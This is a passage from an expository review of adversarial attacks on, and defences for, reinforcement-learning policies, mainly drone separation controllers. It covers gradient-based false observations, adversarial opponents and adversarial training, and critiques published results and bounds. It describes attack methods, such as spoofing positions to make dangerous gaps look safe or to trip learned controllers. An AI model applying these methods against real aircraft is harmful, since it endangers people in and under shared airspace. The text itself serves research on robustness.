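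$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. At the delivery drone's discount factor of 0.99, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$. Suppose the adversary can shift the probabilities by only one percentage point. The limit on the loss is then 198 $R_{\max}$. But no loss can exceed 200 $R_{\max}$ anyway, because the discounted total always lies between −100 and +100 times $R_{\max}$. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing here. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same shift could cost at most 1.8 $R_{\max}$ out of a possible 20.

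Actual losses are usually much smaller than such limits because a drone that receives a correct observation one second later can often undo its mistake. With a constant offset, the drone never receives the correct observation it needs to recover.

### Two situations, one observation

A policy can fail on false observations even if it has no network errors. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues used a small grid world in which an agent must reach a target and avoid traps. The agent looked up the best action for each square in an exact table instead of using a neural network. The adversary could only report a neighbouring square in place of the true one, but this was enough to send the agent into a trap repeatedly.

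A policy fails on such observations because a single observation may not be enough to determine the right action. Suppose two true states can produce the same observation, and no action is right in both. The policy's only input is the observation, so it must give the same action probabilities in each state. If its probability of choosing a right action is $p$ in the first state, that probability is at most $1-p$ in the second. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two states, regardless of network size or training time.

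A drone approaching a point where its route crosses a neighbour's should slow down if the neighbour will get there just before it, and speed up if the neighbour will get there just after it. Position errors of a few tens of metres can make the two cases look identical.

The 234 m example is easier to handle, because slowing down is safe whether the true gap is 150 m or 234 m. If each drone's reported position can be wrong by up to 60 m along the route, an apparent gap of 234 m can be anything from 114 to 354 m. A policy trained with such errors can learn to treat every gap as the smallest it could be. To keep a true gap of 100 m, it would have to keep an apparent gap of at least 220 m. This training makes the policy more cautious without improving its estimate of where the other drone is, so flights are slower and each route holds fewer drones.

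It is sometimes unclear which policy is the cautious choice. In a three-state example from the 2020 paper, the policy that was best without an adversary earned no reward once the adversary swapped its observations, while a policy that chose actions at random still earned some. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under such an adversary, some problems have no policy that is best in every state, because protecting one state means giving up reward in another.

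The controller can tell the two cases apart only with more information, such as past observations. In the grid world, a policy that used its whole history coped with the same adversary, and on the simulated robots, a network with memory withstood attacks better than one without. Wu and colleagues explain that, in the theory of partially observable processes, the controller keeps a *belief state*, an estimate of how probable each true state is, and updates it after every action and observation.

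A drone cannot use its past observations to detect an offset that has been present since take-off. It would need another sensor whose errors have a different cause, such as a camera that can measure the gap directly.

### Other aircraft that behave strangely

An accurate observation can still make a policy fail. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated robots that defeat others purely by the way they move. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the time. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new blocker against that particular runner, with less than 3% of the training the runner had received. The new blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and it won 86% of the time because the runner fell over without being touched.

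When the researchers replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical position, the runner beat the same adversary 99% of the time. But it did worse against the ordinary blocker, whose success rate rose from 47% to 78%. Seeing the blocker helped the runner against normal opponents but made it vulnerable to an abnormal one.

Further training against the adversary cut its success rate to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, they found a new adversary that won at least as often. It physically tripped the runner, so the extra training may have removed some of the confusion.

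For a drone, the equivalent would be a nearby aircraft that weaves, hovers on the route or circles near a junction while broadcasting its true position. Comparing sensors would not expose the problem, because every reading is correct. The aircraft need not be hostile, since a pilot looking for a place to land might fly in much the same way.

Later work has found this weakness in much stronger systems. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that beat KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, in over 97% of games. The adversaries did not play Go well but won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, which human experts could also learn to do. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences, including repeated training against new adversaries and a different network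 design, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three.

An adversary can make a policy fail without taking part in the task. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that never interacted directly with the policy they attacked. In simulated driving, these bystanders reduced the policy's success rate by 80% on a highway and by 40% at an intersection.

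None of these studies tested a drone separation policy, and the effect may be weaker in one. Gleave and colleagues' attack worked much less well when the adversary controlled 15 numbers in the victim's observation than when it controlled 24, and in Zongo and colleagues' design each neighbour supplies six numbers. But Lim and Soh's robot froze because of little more than one person's position.

Drone researchers have begun to train controllers against difficult opponents, mainly for pursuit. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) treats varied opponents as the central challenge and trains each drone against a mixture of earlier opponents rather than just the latest. *Learning Agile Intruder Interception using Differentiable Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) assumes that the intruder flies at constant speed, and lists this as a limitation because a hostile intruder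 would vary its speed.

### A policy that coped outdoors

There is also good evidence that learned policies can cope with much that they never encountered in training. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy entirely in simulation to fly to a goal around obstacles. The policy, which has a memory, receives a depth image, the relative position of the goal, and the aircraft's heading error and rotation rates, and it issues velocity commands 12 times a second.

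To prepare the policy for real flight, the researchers varied the simulation. They added random errors of about 2% to positions and 5% to the drone's movements, blurred the depth images, included delays, and changed the 0.75 kg simulated drone's mass and resistance to rotation by up to 10%.

The real drone weighed more than 7 kg. It flew in a field and in a courtyard with trees, buildings, a pond and a sculpture, in crosswinds of up to 14 km/h. It estimated its position from cameras and inertial sensors in 18 trials and used GNSS in six. All 24 trials succeeded, covering 650 m in total. The camera-based position estimate sometimes drifted by up to 3 m, but the drone still avoided every obstacle.

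Some of the unfamiliar conditions differed only mildly from training. The policy output a velocity command, and the drone's commercial autopilot handled the extra weight. The obstacles were pillars, which the policy had also met in training, and the top speed was 3 m/s. Position drift could contribute little to collisions, because the drone saw the pillars directly in its depth images, but it did affect where the drone stopped. The drone ended up 2.27 m from the goal on average with camera-based positions, against 0.81 m with GNSS. Dutta and colleagues counted a trial as successful if the drone stopped within 1 m of the goal according to the same position estimate that the policy used, so an error in that estimate could not make a trial fail by this measure.

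Twenty-four successes are also too few to show a low failure rate. A policy that fails one flight in ten would still succeed 24 times in a row about 8% of the time. The trials do show that varied training can let a policy succeed well beyond the exact conditions of its simulator, but they included no errors deliberately chosen to mislead it.

### Why chosen errors are harder than natural ones

Natural errors mostly push in different directions and partly cancel out. An adversary can make them all push the same way. Suppose a small change in entry $i$ of the observation alters the policy's output by $w_i$ per unit, and each entry can be wrong by $\epsilon$. The typical effect of errors with random signs, and the largest effect of errors with chosen signs, are

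$$\epsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon\textstyle\sum_i |w_i|$$

If all $n$ entries matter equally, chosen errors change the output $\sqrt{n}$ times as much as random errors of the same size. For Dutta and colleagues' depth image, which has 192 × 108 values, that is a factor of 144. Real networks are more complicated, but the calculation explains why a policy can tolerate heavy random noise in an image and fail under much smaller chosen changes. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026), chosen changes to camera images let an attacker steer several learned visual policies, including one for aerial delivery. The attack required full access to the network and digital control of the camera feed.

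An adversary can also choose when to alter observations, whereas random errors fall on important and unimportant moments alike. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* found that an adversary using the critic to time its changes could succeed while altering only a fraction of the images, and did better than one that altered them equally often without that guidance.

An adversary can also look for rare failures, and one who found such a failure could cause it every time. Training and testing with random variation measure average performance, and a failure that occurs once in 100,000 encounters hardly affects an average. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) tests avoidance manoeuvres for Amazon's MK30 on 10,000 pairs of simulated encounters with helicopters, aeroplanes, ultralights and balloons, all following pseudo-random tracks. This is a sensible way to estimate the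 risk from ordinary traffic, but it would probably miss a failure that rare.

Gleave and colleagues' results show the same difference. They tested their victims against opponents that moved at random or lay limp, which were also unlike anything in training. These opponents won less than 1% of the time in the runner's game and in sumo wrestling, but up to 30–50% of the time in a penalty shoot-out. Most of the victims could therefore handle strange opponents that had not been trained to beat them.

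For a separation policy, lining up many small errors increases their combined effect only modestly. The observation used by Zongo and colleagues has 36 entries, so the increase is at most sixfold. A few big errors are a bigger threat because they can make a dangerous scene look safe, as the two 42 m shifts did. Even a policy that responded perfectly to such an observation would fly too close.

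## Training a policy against worst-case observations

Adversarial training puts false observations into the simulator, so that the policy learns to cope with them before it flies. An adversary looks for the errors that cost the policy most reward, and the policy learns to earn as much as it can despite them. One side's gain is the other's loss, which makes this a *zero-sum game*:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots\big]$$

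Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\nu$ is the adversary's rule for choosing a false observation within the perturbation budget. The ideal policy performs best against the adversary that harms it most. Nobody can calculate this worst-case performance exactly for a large neural network, so training methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

### Early adversaries

Some adversaries in this game disturbed the robot physically instead of falsifying its observations. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained a second network to push simulated robots off balance, for example by applying a force to a one-legged robot's foot. They trained the policy and the adversary in turn, holding one fixed while the other improved. The team warned that a policy facing an adversary that never changes could learn to beat only that adversary, and that very strong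 forces make learning unstable because, in the extreme case, the policy fails whatever it does. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that weak attacks produce little robustness.

Researchers who trained policies on false observations usually used the critic's gradient to choose the errors, and the results were poor. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained the one-legged hopper this way, attacking half of all training steps with the observation that had the lowest value $V(\hat s)$. Even without attacks after training, the robot's average reward fell from 3,168 to 174. When they attacked every training step, it fell to 6.

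A *smoothness term* worked much better. It penalises the policy for how far any false observation within the budget could change its action. With this term, the hopper scored about 3,500 with accurate observations and 1,403 under the most damaging attack, compared with 734 for the nominal policy.

In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained policies against the learned adversary described earlier, which took turns to train with the policy as in the work of Pinto and colleagues. They trained 21 policies with each method, attacked all of them in six ways, and reported the policy of median robustness. These are its average rewards under the most damaging attack:

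| Training method | Hopper | Walker | Ant (four legs) | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| Errors from the critic's gradient | 291 | 733 | −672 | 447 |
| Smoothness term | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| Learned adversary | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| Learned adversary, memory and smoothness term | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

The combination did best on every robot. With accurate observations, the smoothness term alone cut the half-cheetah's reward from 7,117 to 3,632, while the combination cut it to 6,157.

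### A worst case from one gradient

Zongo and colleagues returned to using the critic's gradient for their delivery drones, but made several changes that may explain why their training did not collapse. They first trained a nominal policy and its critic on accurate observations and froze both. They then trained a second policy, the *robust policy*. The simulator still computed the reward from the true positions, but after each step it replaced the drone's next observation with a false one with probability $R$, the corruption rate, which varied between 0 and 50% during training.

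To find the false observation, the simulator applies the gradient-sign method to the frozen critic. If $g_i$ is the gradient for entry $i$, small errors $\delta_i$ change the critic's estimate by about

$$g_1\delta_1 + g_2\delta_2 + \dots$$

Each entry contributes separately, so the sum is lowest when every entry moves by its full limit $\kappa_i$ against the gradient:

$$\Xi^{*} = S - \kappa \odot \text{sign}\big(\nabla V(S)\big)$$

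Here $S$ is the true state, $\Xi^{*}$ is the false observation, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The limits are the 60 m, 2 m/s and 5° given earlier. For example, if the critic's estimate rises by 0.002 for every metre that a neighbour is farther ahead, the adversary reports the neighbour 60 m nearer, which lowers the estimate by about 0.12.

This takes one gradient per observation, whereas a ten-step search takes ten. The difference matters because adversarial training usually requires a lot of computation, as Wu and colleagues note in their survey.

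Because the critic's slope is not really constant across the budget, the formula can misjudge the worst-case value. Zongo and colleagues prove a limit on this mistake:

$$\frac{L_V}{2}\,\lVert\kappa\rVert_2^2$$

$L_V$ measures how quickly the critic's slope can change, and $\lVert\kappa\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared limits. Halving every limit cuts the possible approximation error to a quarter, so the approximation is very good for small observation errors. But 60 m is not small when an NMAC begins at 100 m. For six aircraft, the squared limits add up to about 43,000, so the theorem is useful only if the slope hardly changes. The slope probably changes most near 100 m, where the penalty jumps by a full point.

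The critic's slope changes abruptly where its straight-line pieces join, so no finite $L_V$ exists there. For this case, Zongo and colleagues give a replacement limit that depends on how much the slope varies within the permitted range. The formula is exact if the whole range lies within one piece, but this is unlikely for a range 120 m wide in each position.

### Keeping decisions steady

Two further terms in the training objective compare the policy's action probabilities in different situations. Both use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose a policy slows down, holds speed or speeds up with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% on the true observation, and 60%, 30% and 10% on the false one. The divergence is about 0.12.

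The *invariance* term penalises the divergence between the policy's decisions on the true observation and on the false one. The *anchoring* term penalises the divergence between the robust policy and the nominal policy when both receive the true observation. Both terms have a weight of 0.01.

A policy can easily satisfy the invariance term by ignoring the observation. A drone that always holds speed, for example, acts the same whatever it observes, but it will fly into its neighbours. Anchoring discourages this by keeping the robust policy close to one that already separates traffic well.

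### Results in simulation

Zongo and colleagues compared the two policies in BlueSky over 100 episodes at each corruption rate. With accurate observations, both had almost no NMACs, so the robust training did not make normal flight less safe. The nominal policy's NMAC count stayed near zero up to a corruption rate of about 25%, then rose steeply to about 18 per episode at 95%. The robust policy's count stayed near zero up to about 35% and was about 5 per episode at 95%.

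The training therefore extended the nearly NMAC-free range by only about ten percentage points. The reduction at 95% is more impressive, because the policy never trained at rates above 50%, but 5 NMACs per episode is still far too many for real traffic. "Near zero" is also imprecise, because even if 100 test episodes had no NMACs, they could still occur in about 3% of episodes.

The researchers also removed each term in turn. Without the anchoring term, the policy had many NMACs even when every observation was accurate. Without the invariance term, the policy performed well at low corruption rates but deteriorated sharply above about 50%. The invariance term seems to matter mainly at corruption rates where the full method no longer keeps NMACs close to zero.

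Zongo and colleagues did not train a policy on random errors of the same size or with another robust method, so, as they acknowledge, the experiment cannot show whether their adversary is better than either. They report no flight times, although a policy can avoid some NMACs by flying more slowly. They also report no repeated training runs, and training twice with the same method can produce policies that differ greatly in robustness.

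Another limit is that the errors are independent from one step to the next, unlike those in real spoofing. Zongo and colleagues expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent. The 35% figure therefore doesn't measure how much real interference the drone could withstand.

### Hidden danger or false alarm

The formula uses the $V(\hat s)$ shortcut, so it tends to produce observations that look dangerous rather than ones that hide danger. In the earlier example of two drones 150 m apart, it would tend to shift each one 60 m towards the other, making the gap look like 30 m. The rear drone would probably brake, which is the right response.

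Zongo and Wei use such pessimistic observations as a defence, while their adversary makes neighbours look farther away. At full strength, that adversary caused only 0.67 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per episode for a nominal policy, whereas the value-minimising adversary caused about 18 at a corruption rate of 95%. The comparison is rough because the nominal policies may differ and only the value-minimising adversary altered headings, but observations that look dangerous can still do serious harm.

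One possible reason is that large shifts can reverse the apparent order of two drones. Suppose one drone is following 110 m behind another. If the adversary moves each reported position 60 m towards the other, the front drone appears to be 10 m behind the rear one. The two may then move closer together, as the front drone brakes for a neighbour that seems to be ahead and the rear drone speeds up to get away from one that seems to be behind.

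Another explanation is that the formula uses only the sign of the gradient, so even an entry that barely affects the critic's estimate moves by its full limit. The nominal policy never trained on drones well to the side of their routes, and the critic's slope in that direction may be mostly an accident of training. The adversary still uses that slope to shift the drone's observed position up to 60 m sideways. Some of the 18 NMACs may therefore come from observations that are merely unfamiliar to the policy. Zongo and colleagues do not describe which speed commands the false observations caused, so it is unclear how much each effect contributed.

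This uncertainty affects what the robust policy has learned. The invariance term rewards the policy for acting the same whether a 150 m gap is observed correctly or appears to be 30 m. It could do this by braking in both cases, which would also help when an error hides danger. Or it could learn to give less weight to apparent closeness, which would not help and might be dangerous if the closeness is real. The true reward discourages the second solution, but Zongo and colleagues did not test the robust policy against an adversary that hides danger.

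### How much the loss bound guarantees

Zongo and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the reward that corrupted observations can cost:

$$\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$$

$B$ is the average KL divergence between the policy's decisions on true and false observations, which the invariance term is meant to reduce. $Q_{\max}$ is the largest magnitude that any action's value can have.

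Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, converts the divergence into a limit on how far the action probabilities can differ. This in turn limits the return lost from one corrupted decision to $Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$. The formula then adds up this loss over all future steps, of which a fraction $R$ are corrupted.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 0.35$, the fraction at the front equals 34.65. Values lie between $-Q_{\max}$ and $+Q_{\max}$, so no loss can exceed $2Q_{\max}$ in any case. The formula therefore says nothing new unless

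$$34.65\sqrt{2B} < 2, \quad\text{or}\quad B < 0.0017$$

At that level, the action probabilities on true and false observations can differ by at most about three percentage points on average. The divergence in the example above, where the chance of slowing down fell from 80% to 60%, is about 70 times as large.

The real threshold is lower still, because every reward in this simulation is zero or negative. Values therefore lie between $-Q_{\max}$ and zero, no loss can exceed $Q_{\max}$, and $B$ must be below about 0.0004. Even this would rule out only the worst outcome. Suppose the worst value is −10, roughly the penalty for ten seconds within 100 m of one neighbour. To guarantee that corruption lowers the value by less than the penalty for one such second, $B$ would have to be below about 0.000004. Zongo and colleagues do not report the value of $B$ for their policy, so the bound gives no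 numerical guarantee for that policy.

The bound is also misstated. It defines the loss using the value of the false state, $V(\Xi^{*})$, as if the drone were really there. The drone that always holds speed acts identically on every observation, so $B$ is zero and the formula allows no loss. But a false state with a neighbour close ahead has a lower value than the true one, so this loss is above zero and the inequality fails. The proof actually bounds the loss from acting on false observations, which is more useful. The formula holds for that loss, provided that $B$ is an average over the states the drone visits while under attack.

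The bound explains why consistent decisions help, and it is reasonable that the possible loss grows in proportion to the corruption rate. But the evidence that this policy is safer comes from the simulation.

### Other recent defences

The closest recent comparison is Ahmed's (2026) *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, which trained four simulated robots to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid without blocking one another. Like the delivery drones, the robots shared one PPO policy, and each acted on its own observation, a 5 × 5 window around it. The adversary looked for the change that made the policy least likely to choose the action it would have chosen on the true observation, rather than the change that minimised a value. This avoids the problem of false alarms with harmless effects.

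Ahmed also used a frozen network to generate the attacks. When the attacks came from a network that changed along with the policy, the policy soon chose nearly the same action every time and stopped exploring. This supports Zongo and colleagues' decision to freeze their critic, but a policy trained against a frozen network may still learn to beat only that one adversary.

Under the nominal policy, 95.8% of the robots reached their goals with accurate observations, but only 2.5% did in the worst of 21 attack settings. Adversarial training with smoothness terms raised the worst-case success rate to 59.2%. Adding a term that rewards the policy for keeping its preferred action under random noise raised it to 77.5%, while success with accurate observations stayed at about 95%.

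These gains probably overstate the improvement. The 2.5% came from a single gradient step. A repeated search with the same budget and five random starting points should normally do at least as much damage, but it left the nominal policy at 72.5%, and the best training method raised success by only ten points, to 82.5%. The search evidently missed the worst errors, and other attacks may do more damage than any that Ahmed tried. The robots could also wait in place, whereas the simulated delivery drone cannot fly slower than 7.5 m/s.

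*Ensemble* defences combine several models or corrections in the hope that they won't all fail on the same input. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) builds up a set of policies and critics for a drone. During training, the drone executes a weighted mixture of its own action and an adversary's, with the adversary's share starting at 10%. Like the forces used by Pinto and colleagues, this disturbs what the drone does rather than what it observes.

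An ensemble can also correct the policy's input without changing the policy. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025), Mohan, Rößle and colleagues did this for a simulated car on a motorway. They passed each false observation through three corrections and averaged the results. The first correction added a little random noise. The second was an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct normal observations. The third kept only the main patterns of variation in normal data.

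The attack raised the car's collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50 per episode. Each correction alone reduced it to about 0.25, and an ensemble that averaged all three reduced it to 0.09. In merging traffic, the ensemble reduced the rate from 0.69 to 0.02. This approach requires no retraining, so an operator could add it to an existing policy.

The attack was weak, however. It used a single gradient step and did not account for the corrections. A little random noise halved the collisions, which suggests that the attack depended on very exact values. Mohan and colleagues did not test an adversary that knew about the ensemble. Averaging is also unlikely to help with a large, plausible position error. The false 234 m gap in the earlier example produces an ordinary-looking scene, and an autoencoder trained to reproduce ordinary scenes would probably pass it on almost unchanged.

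## Holding up against attacks not seen in training

Zongo and colleagues tested their robust policy on errors generated by the same formula they had used in training. A real attacker might shift the false positions in another direction, sustain them for longer, or attack a different sensor. A defence *transfers* if training against one kind of error also protects the policy against another.

Three drone controllers are designed to hold up against attacks not seen in training. Panda and colleagues strengthen the false observations in stages, Panda and Guo switch between several policies, and Dash and colleagues train a network with memory to infer what is wrong with the sensors. All three groups report better results than with ordinary adversarial training. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the new attacks differed from those used in training and on how each group defined success.

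### Training against disturbed actions

The curriculum and the switching design both start with *action-robust training*, the method mentioned earlier in which the drone carries out a mixture of the policy's action and an adversary's:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{adversary}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the adversary's share. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the policy chooses a heading of 30° while the adversary chooses 90°, the path planner receives 36°. The policy and the adversary play the zero-sum game described earlier, and a single critic rates the mixed actions. Panda and Guo developed the method for drones in *Action robust reinforcement learning for air mobility deconfliction against conflict induced spoofing* (2024). The method increased the number of conflict-free paths under spoofing.

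Disturbed actions can prepare a policy for false observations because a false observation does harm only by changing the action. A policy whose actions often go slightly wrong in training learns to leave a margin for error. But the adversary's share of the action, $\alpha$, limits this protection. When $\alpha$ is 0.1, the adversary can move the heading only a tenth of the way towards its own choice, whereas a false position can make the policy choose a completely different heading. A larger $\alpha$ allows larger disturbances, but in Panda and colleagues' simulations, the average reward fell and became more variable as $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 0.4.

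### Strengthening the errors in stages

Panda and colleagues further train the $\alpha = 0.1$ policy on a *curriculum*, a series of increasingly difficult training stages. The drone flies to a goal around moving obstacles, using the same kind of path planner as in Panda and Guo's design. In each stage, they run a ten-step gradient search for false observations that lower the critic's estimate for a nominal DDPG policy. The perturbation budget rises from 2.0 to 5.0 over 13 stages, in steps of 0.25. The curriculum took about 2.4 hours on one graphics card.

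Stronger attacks could distort what the critic learned in earlier stages. To limit this, Panda and colleagues monitor its temporal-difference (TD) errors, the gaps between its estimate at one step and the estimate that the next step implies:

$$\delta = r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the critic's estimate is −10, the drone then receives a reward of −1, and the critic's next estimate is −12. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward and the next estimate imply a value of −1 + 0.99 × (−12), or about −12.9. The TD error is about −2.9, so the first estimate was too high.

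In each stage, Panda and colleagues freeze the previous critic and train the new one to produce a similar spread of TD errors under the stronger attack. They measure similarity by *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance that the values in one sample would have to move to match the other. For two samples of equal size, this can be calculated by sorting both and averaging the differences between values in the same position. If the old critic's errors are 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the new critic's are 6, 2, 9 and 3, the new errors sort to 2, 3, 6 and 9. They differ from the old ones by 1, 1, 2 and 4, so the distance is 2. The real samples contain 128 values each.

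Training adjusts the critic to reduce this distance, then updates the policy and the adversary as before. At the end of the stage, the new critic's errors become the reference for the next stage.

The critic can be inaccurate even if its errors have a similar spread. The distance would be zero if the new critic made the same four errors in four different situations, and Panda and colleagues train the critic on no other signal during the curriculum. They also square each TD error before comparing the samples, so an estimate that is 2.9 too high counts the same as one that is 2.9 too low, even though the method is a response to overestimated values.

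Stages of 0.25 produced higher and steadier rewards under spoofing than stages of 1.0 or 2.0. This fits the idea that gradual change helps, but training with smaller stages also takes more of them. If every stage lasted equally long, the policy with stages of 0.25 trained more than three times as long as the one with stages of 1.0.

### Near-perfect success under a constant error

The main test added a constant error to the drone's reported position throughout the flight, a kind of attack that the curriculum did not include. The adapted policy completed 99–100% of its missions at every traffic density, with 100 test flights at each. The best of the robust methods that Panda and colleagues compared it with completed 20–24%, and three others failed almost every time. An undefended DDPG policy did better than all of these robust methods, though much worse than the adapted policy. Training a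 policy against one kind of error can apparently make it more vulnerable to another kind than a policy with no defence.

The success rate is the share of missions in which the drone reaches its destination within 500 steps. It does not measure collisions, and Panda and colleagues warn against reading it as a safety measure. A drone could score 100% even if it passed too close to every obstacle.

It is also unclear how the adapted policy reached the goal. The policy has no memory, and it can't detect a constant position error from a single observation. If the reported position is 3 units too far east, a drone that flies to where the goal appears to be will stop 3 units too far west.

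The error may have been too small to matter. The drone starts about 13 units from its goal and has a protective radius of 1.5 units. Panda and colleagues don't report the size of the error in the main test, but in a related test it was 0.05 units. If 1.5 units stood for the 100 m NMAC distance, 0.05 units would be about 3 m, which is a small error for satellite navigation in a city. But if the error was that small, it is hard to explain why so many other policies failed.

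Alternatively, the simulator may have judged arrival by the reported position, in which case the drone could miss its real destination and still be counted as successful.

The path planner may also have used the true position. In the published equations, the planner steers from the drone's actual position towards the actual goal, and the policy only adjusts the pull of the goal, the push of the obstacles and a direction. If the attack changed only the policy's observation, the planner would still have steered the drone towards the true goal. On a real drone, the planner would normally receive the same false position as the policy. Panda and colleagues do not specify which position the planner or the success test used.

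There are no success rates for flights without an attack, so some of the other methods' policies may have failed because they flew badly even with accurate observations. One of them used the smoothness term of Zhang and colleagues with a budget of 4.0, and trained for either 40 or 100 episodes (the paper gives both numbers). The course measures only about 10 units by 8. If the budget is in the same units, a policy trained to act the same despite errors of 4 units in any direction has to ignore much of the information about where the goal is.

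Spoofing also influenced the choice of the final policy. Panda and colleagues compared the versions saved at budgets of 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0 under a constant position error of 0.05 units, with eight moving obstacles. They kept the 4.0 version because it had the lowest median number of conflicts. All three versions had similar averages, so this choice cannot account for the gap between 24% and 99%, but the attack was not entirely unseen because it was used to select the policy. In the same comparison, the adapted policies had fewer conflicts than the policy they started from, which is the evidence most relevant to collisions. However, that result applies only to the very small error, and tests of independently trained policies remain future work.

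### An error that hides obstacles

Panda and colleagues also tested an attack that gradually moves the drone's reported position up to 8 m away from the nearest obstacle, so that the obstacle appears farther off. This is more dangerous than a false alarm, as the earlier example of the 234 m gap showed.

Most of the policies still reached the goal. The adapted policy earned the highest reward and needed up to about 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative. It also had the smallest difference between its apparent and true minimum distance from an obstacle. Panda and colleagues interpret this as a more accurate internal representation of risk, but the attack determines the size of the position error. Because the attack begins only near an obstacle and takes time to build up, a smaller difference probably means that the drone kept farther away or passed more quickly. Keeping farther away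 would make the flight safer, but passing quickly might not. The true distances would help show whether the drone kept farther away, but the results include them only for representative flights.

The scale is uncertain here as well, because Panda and colleagues give no conversion between units and metres. If one unit is a metre, an 8 m error is more than half the length of the course and over five times the protective radius. If 1.5 units stand for 100 m, the same error is only 0.12 units.

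### A certificate that needs the attack first

Panda and colleagues also derive a limit, which they call a certificate, on how far an unseen attack can change the policy's return (its total reward):

$$\big|\text{expected return under attack} - \text{average return in training}\big| \;\le\; \text{Rad}_K + C\,D + \text{sampling error}$$

The sampling error shrinks as the number of training episodes grows. The Rademacher complexity, $\text{Rad}_K$, measures how easily a policy of this type could do well in those episodes by luck. $D$ is the Wasserstein distance between the TD errors under the new attack and those in the last stage of the curriculum, and $C$ is a constant.

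Calculating $D$ requires running the policy under the new attack and collecting its TD errors. That run also produces the rewards, which measure the loss directly. The certificate therefore covers any attack that disturbs the critic about as much as the last stage did, but it doesn't identify those attacks in advance. A drone could not calculate $D$ in flight either, because the TD error includes the reward, which depends on true positions.

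Even a small $D$ would permit a large loss. The constant $C$ depends on how sharply the reward and the critic's estimates change with the observation, and Panda and colleagues measured both. With their measurements, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 500-step flight, $C$ is roughly 600, so a $D$ of 0.1 would allow the return to change by as much as 60. For comparison, a flight that lost one point at every step would have a return of about −100.

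The proof also assumes that similar TD errors come from similar situations, which is generally false. The standard result is the converse, that similar situations produce similar TD errors if TD errors change smoothly from one situation to another. An observation in this task has nine numbers and a TD error is only one, so very different situations can have the same TD error.

A simpler argument would support a similar limit. The return of a completed flight equals the critic's first estimate plus the discounted sum of the TD errors that follow, because each later estimate cancels out:

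$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \;=\; Q_0 + \delta_1 + \gamma\delta_2 + \gamma^2\delta_3 + \dots$$

If an attack doesn't change the initial value estimate or the average TD error at any step, it doesn't change the average return either. But this holds only if the average is taken over signed errors, and the curriculum's training measure discards the signs.

### Switching between policies

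Panda and Guo found that no single action-robust policy was best at every attack strength. They trained four, with adversary shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, kept a nominal DDPG policy as a fifth option, and added a rule for choosing which policy controls the drone. *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (Havens, Jiang and Sarkar, 2018) had earlier proposed a learned hierarchy that does not assume a particular model of attack.

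Choosing among policies is like choosing among slot machines whose payout rates can be learned only by playing. *Thompson sampling*, a standard solution, keeps a record of each policy's successes and failures. Suppose policy A has three successes and one failure, and policy B has one of each. The sampler converts each record into a range of plausible success rates (a Beta distribution), which is wide for a short record and narrow for a long one. It then draws one value at random from each range and selects the policy with the higher value. It selects A most of the time, but still selects B often enough to add to B's record.

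The *discounted* version multiplies all the old counts by a factor below 1 (0.8 in Panda and Guo) before it adds a new result, so that the sampler can adapt when the attack changes. If B wins the next draw and fails, A's record becomes 2.4 successes and 0.8 failures, and B's becomes 0.8 successes and 1.8 failures.

Panda and Guo have since retitled the paper *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace*. In the first version, from June 2025, they tested the design over 100 flights with several moving obstacles. The attack was a 50-step gradient search, stronger than the attacks used to prepare the sampler. They report a 50% improvement in average reward. The design had about 5% more conflict-free flights than adversarial training, and about 10% more than a method in which the adversary sometimes takes full control of the action.

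With 100 flights per method, chance alone often produces a difference of five conflict-free flights. The number of conflicts also varied less with adversarial training. Switching had the highest reward in a separate spoofing test, but the position error in that test was only 0.04–0.06 units, about one-thirtieth of the drone's protective radius.

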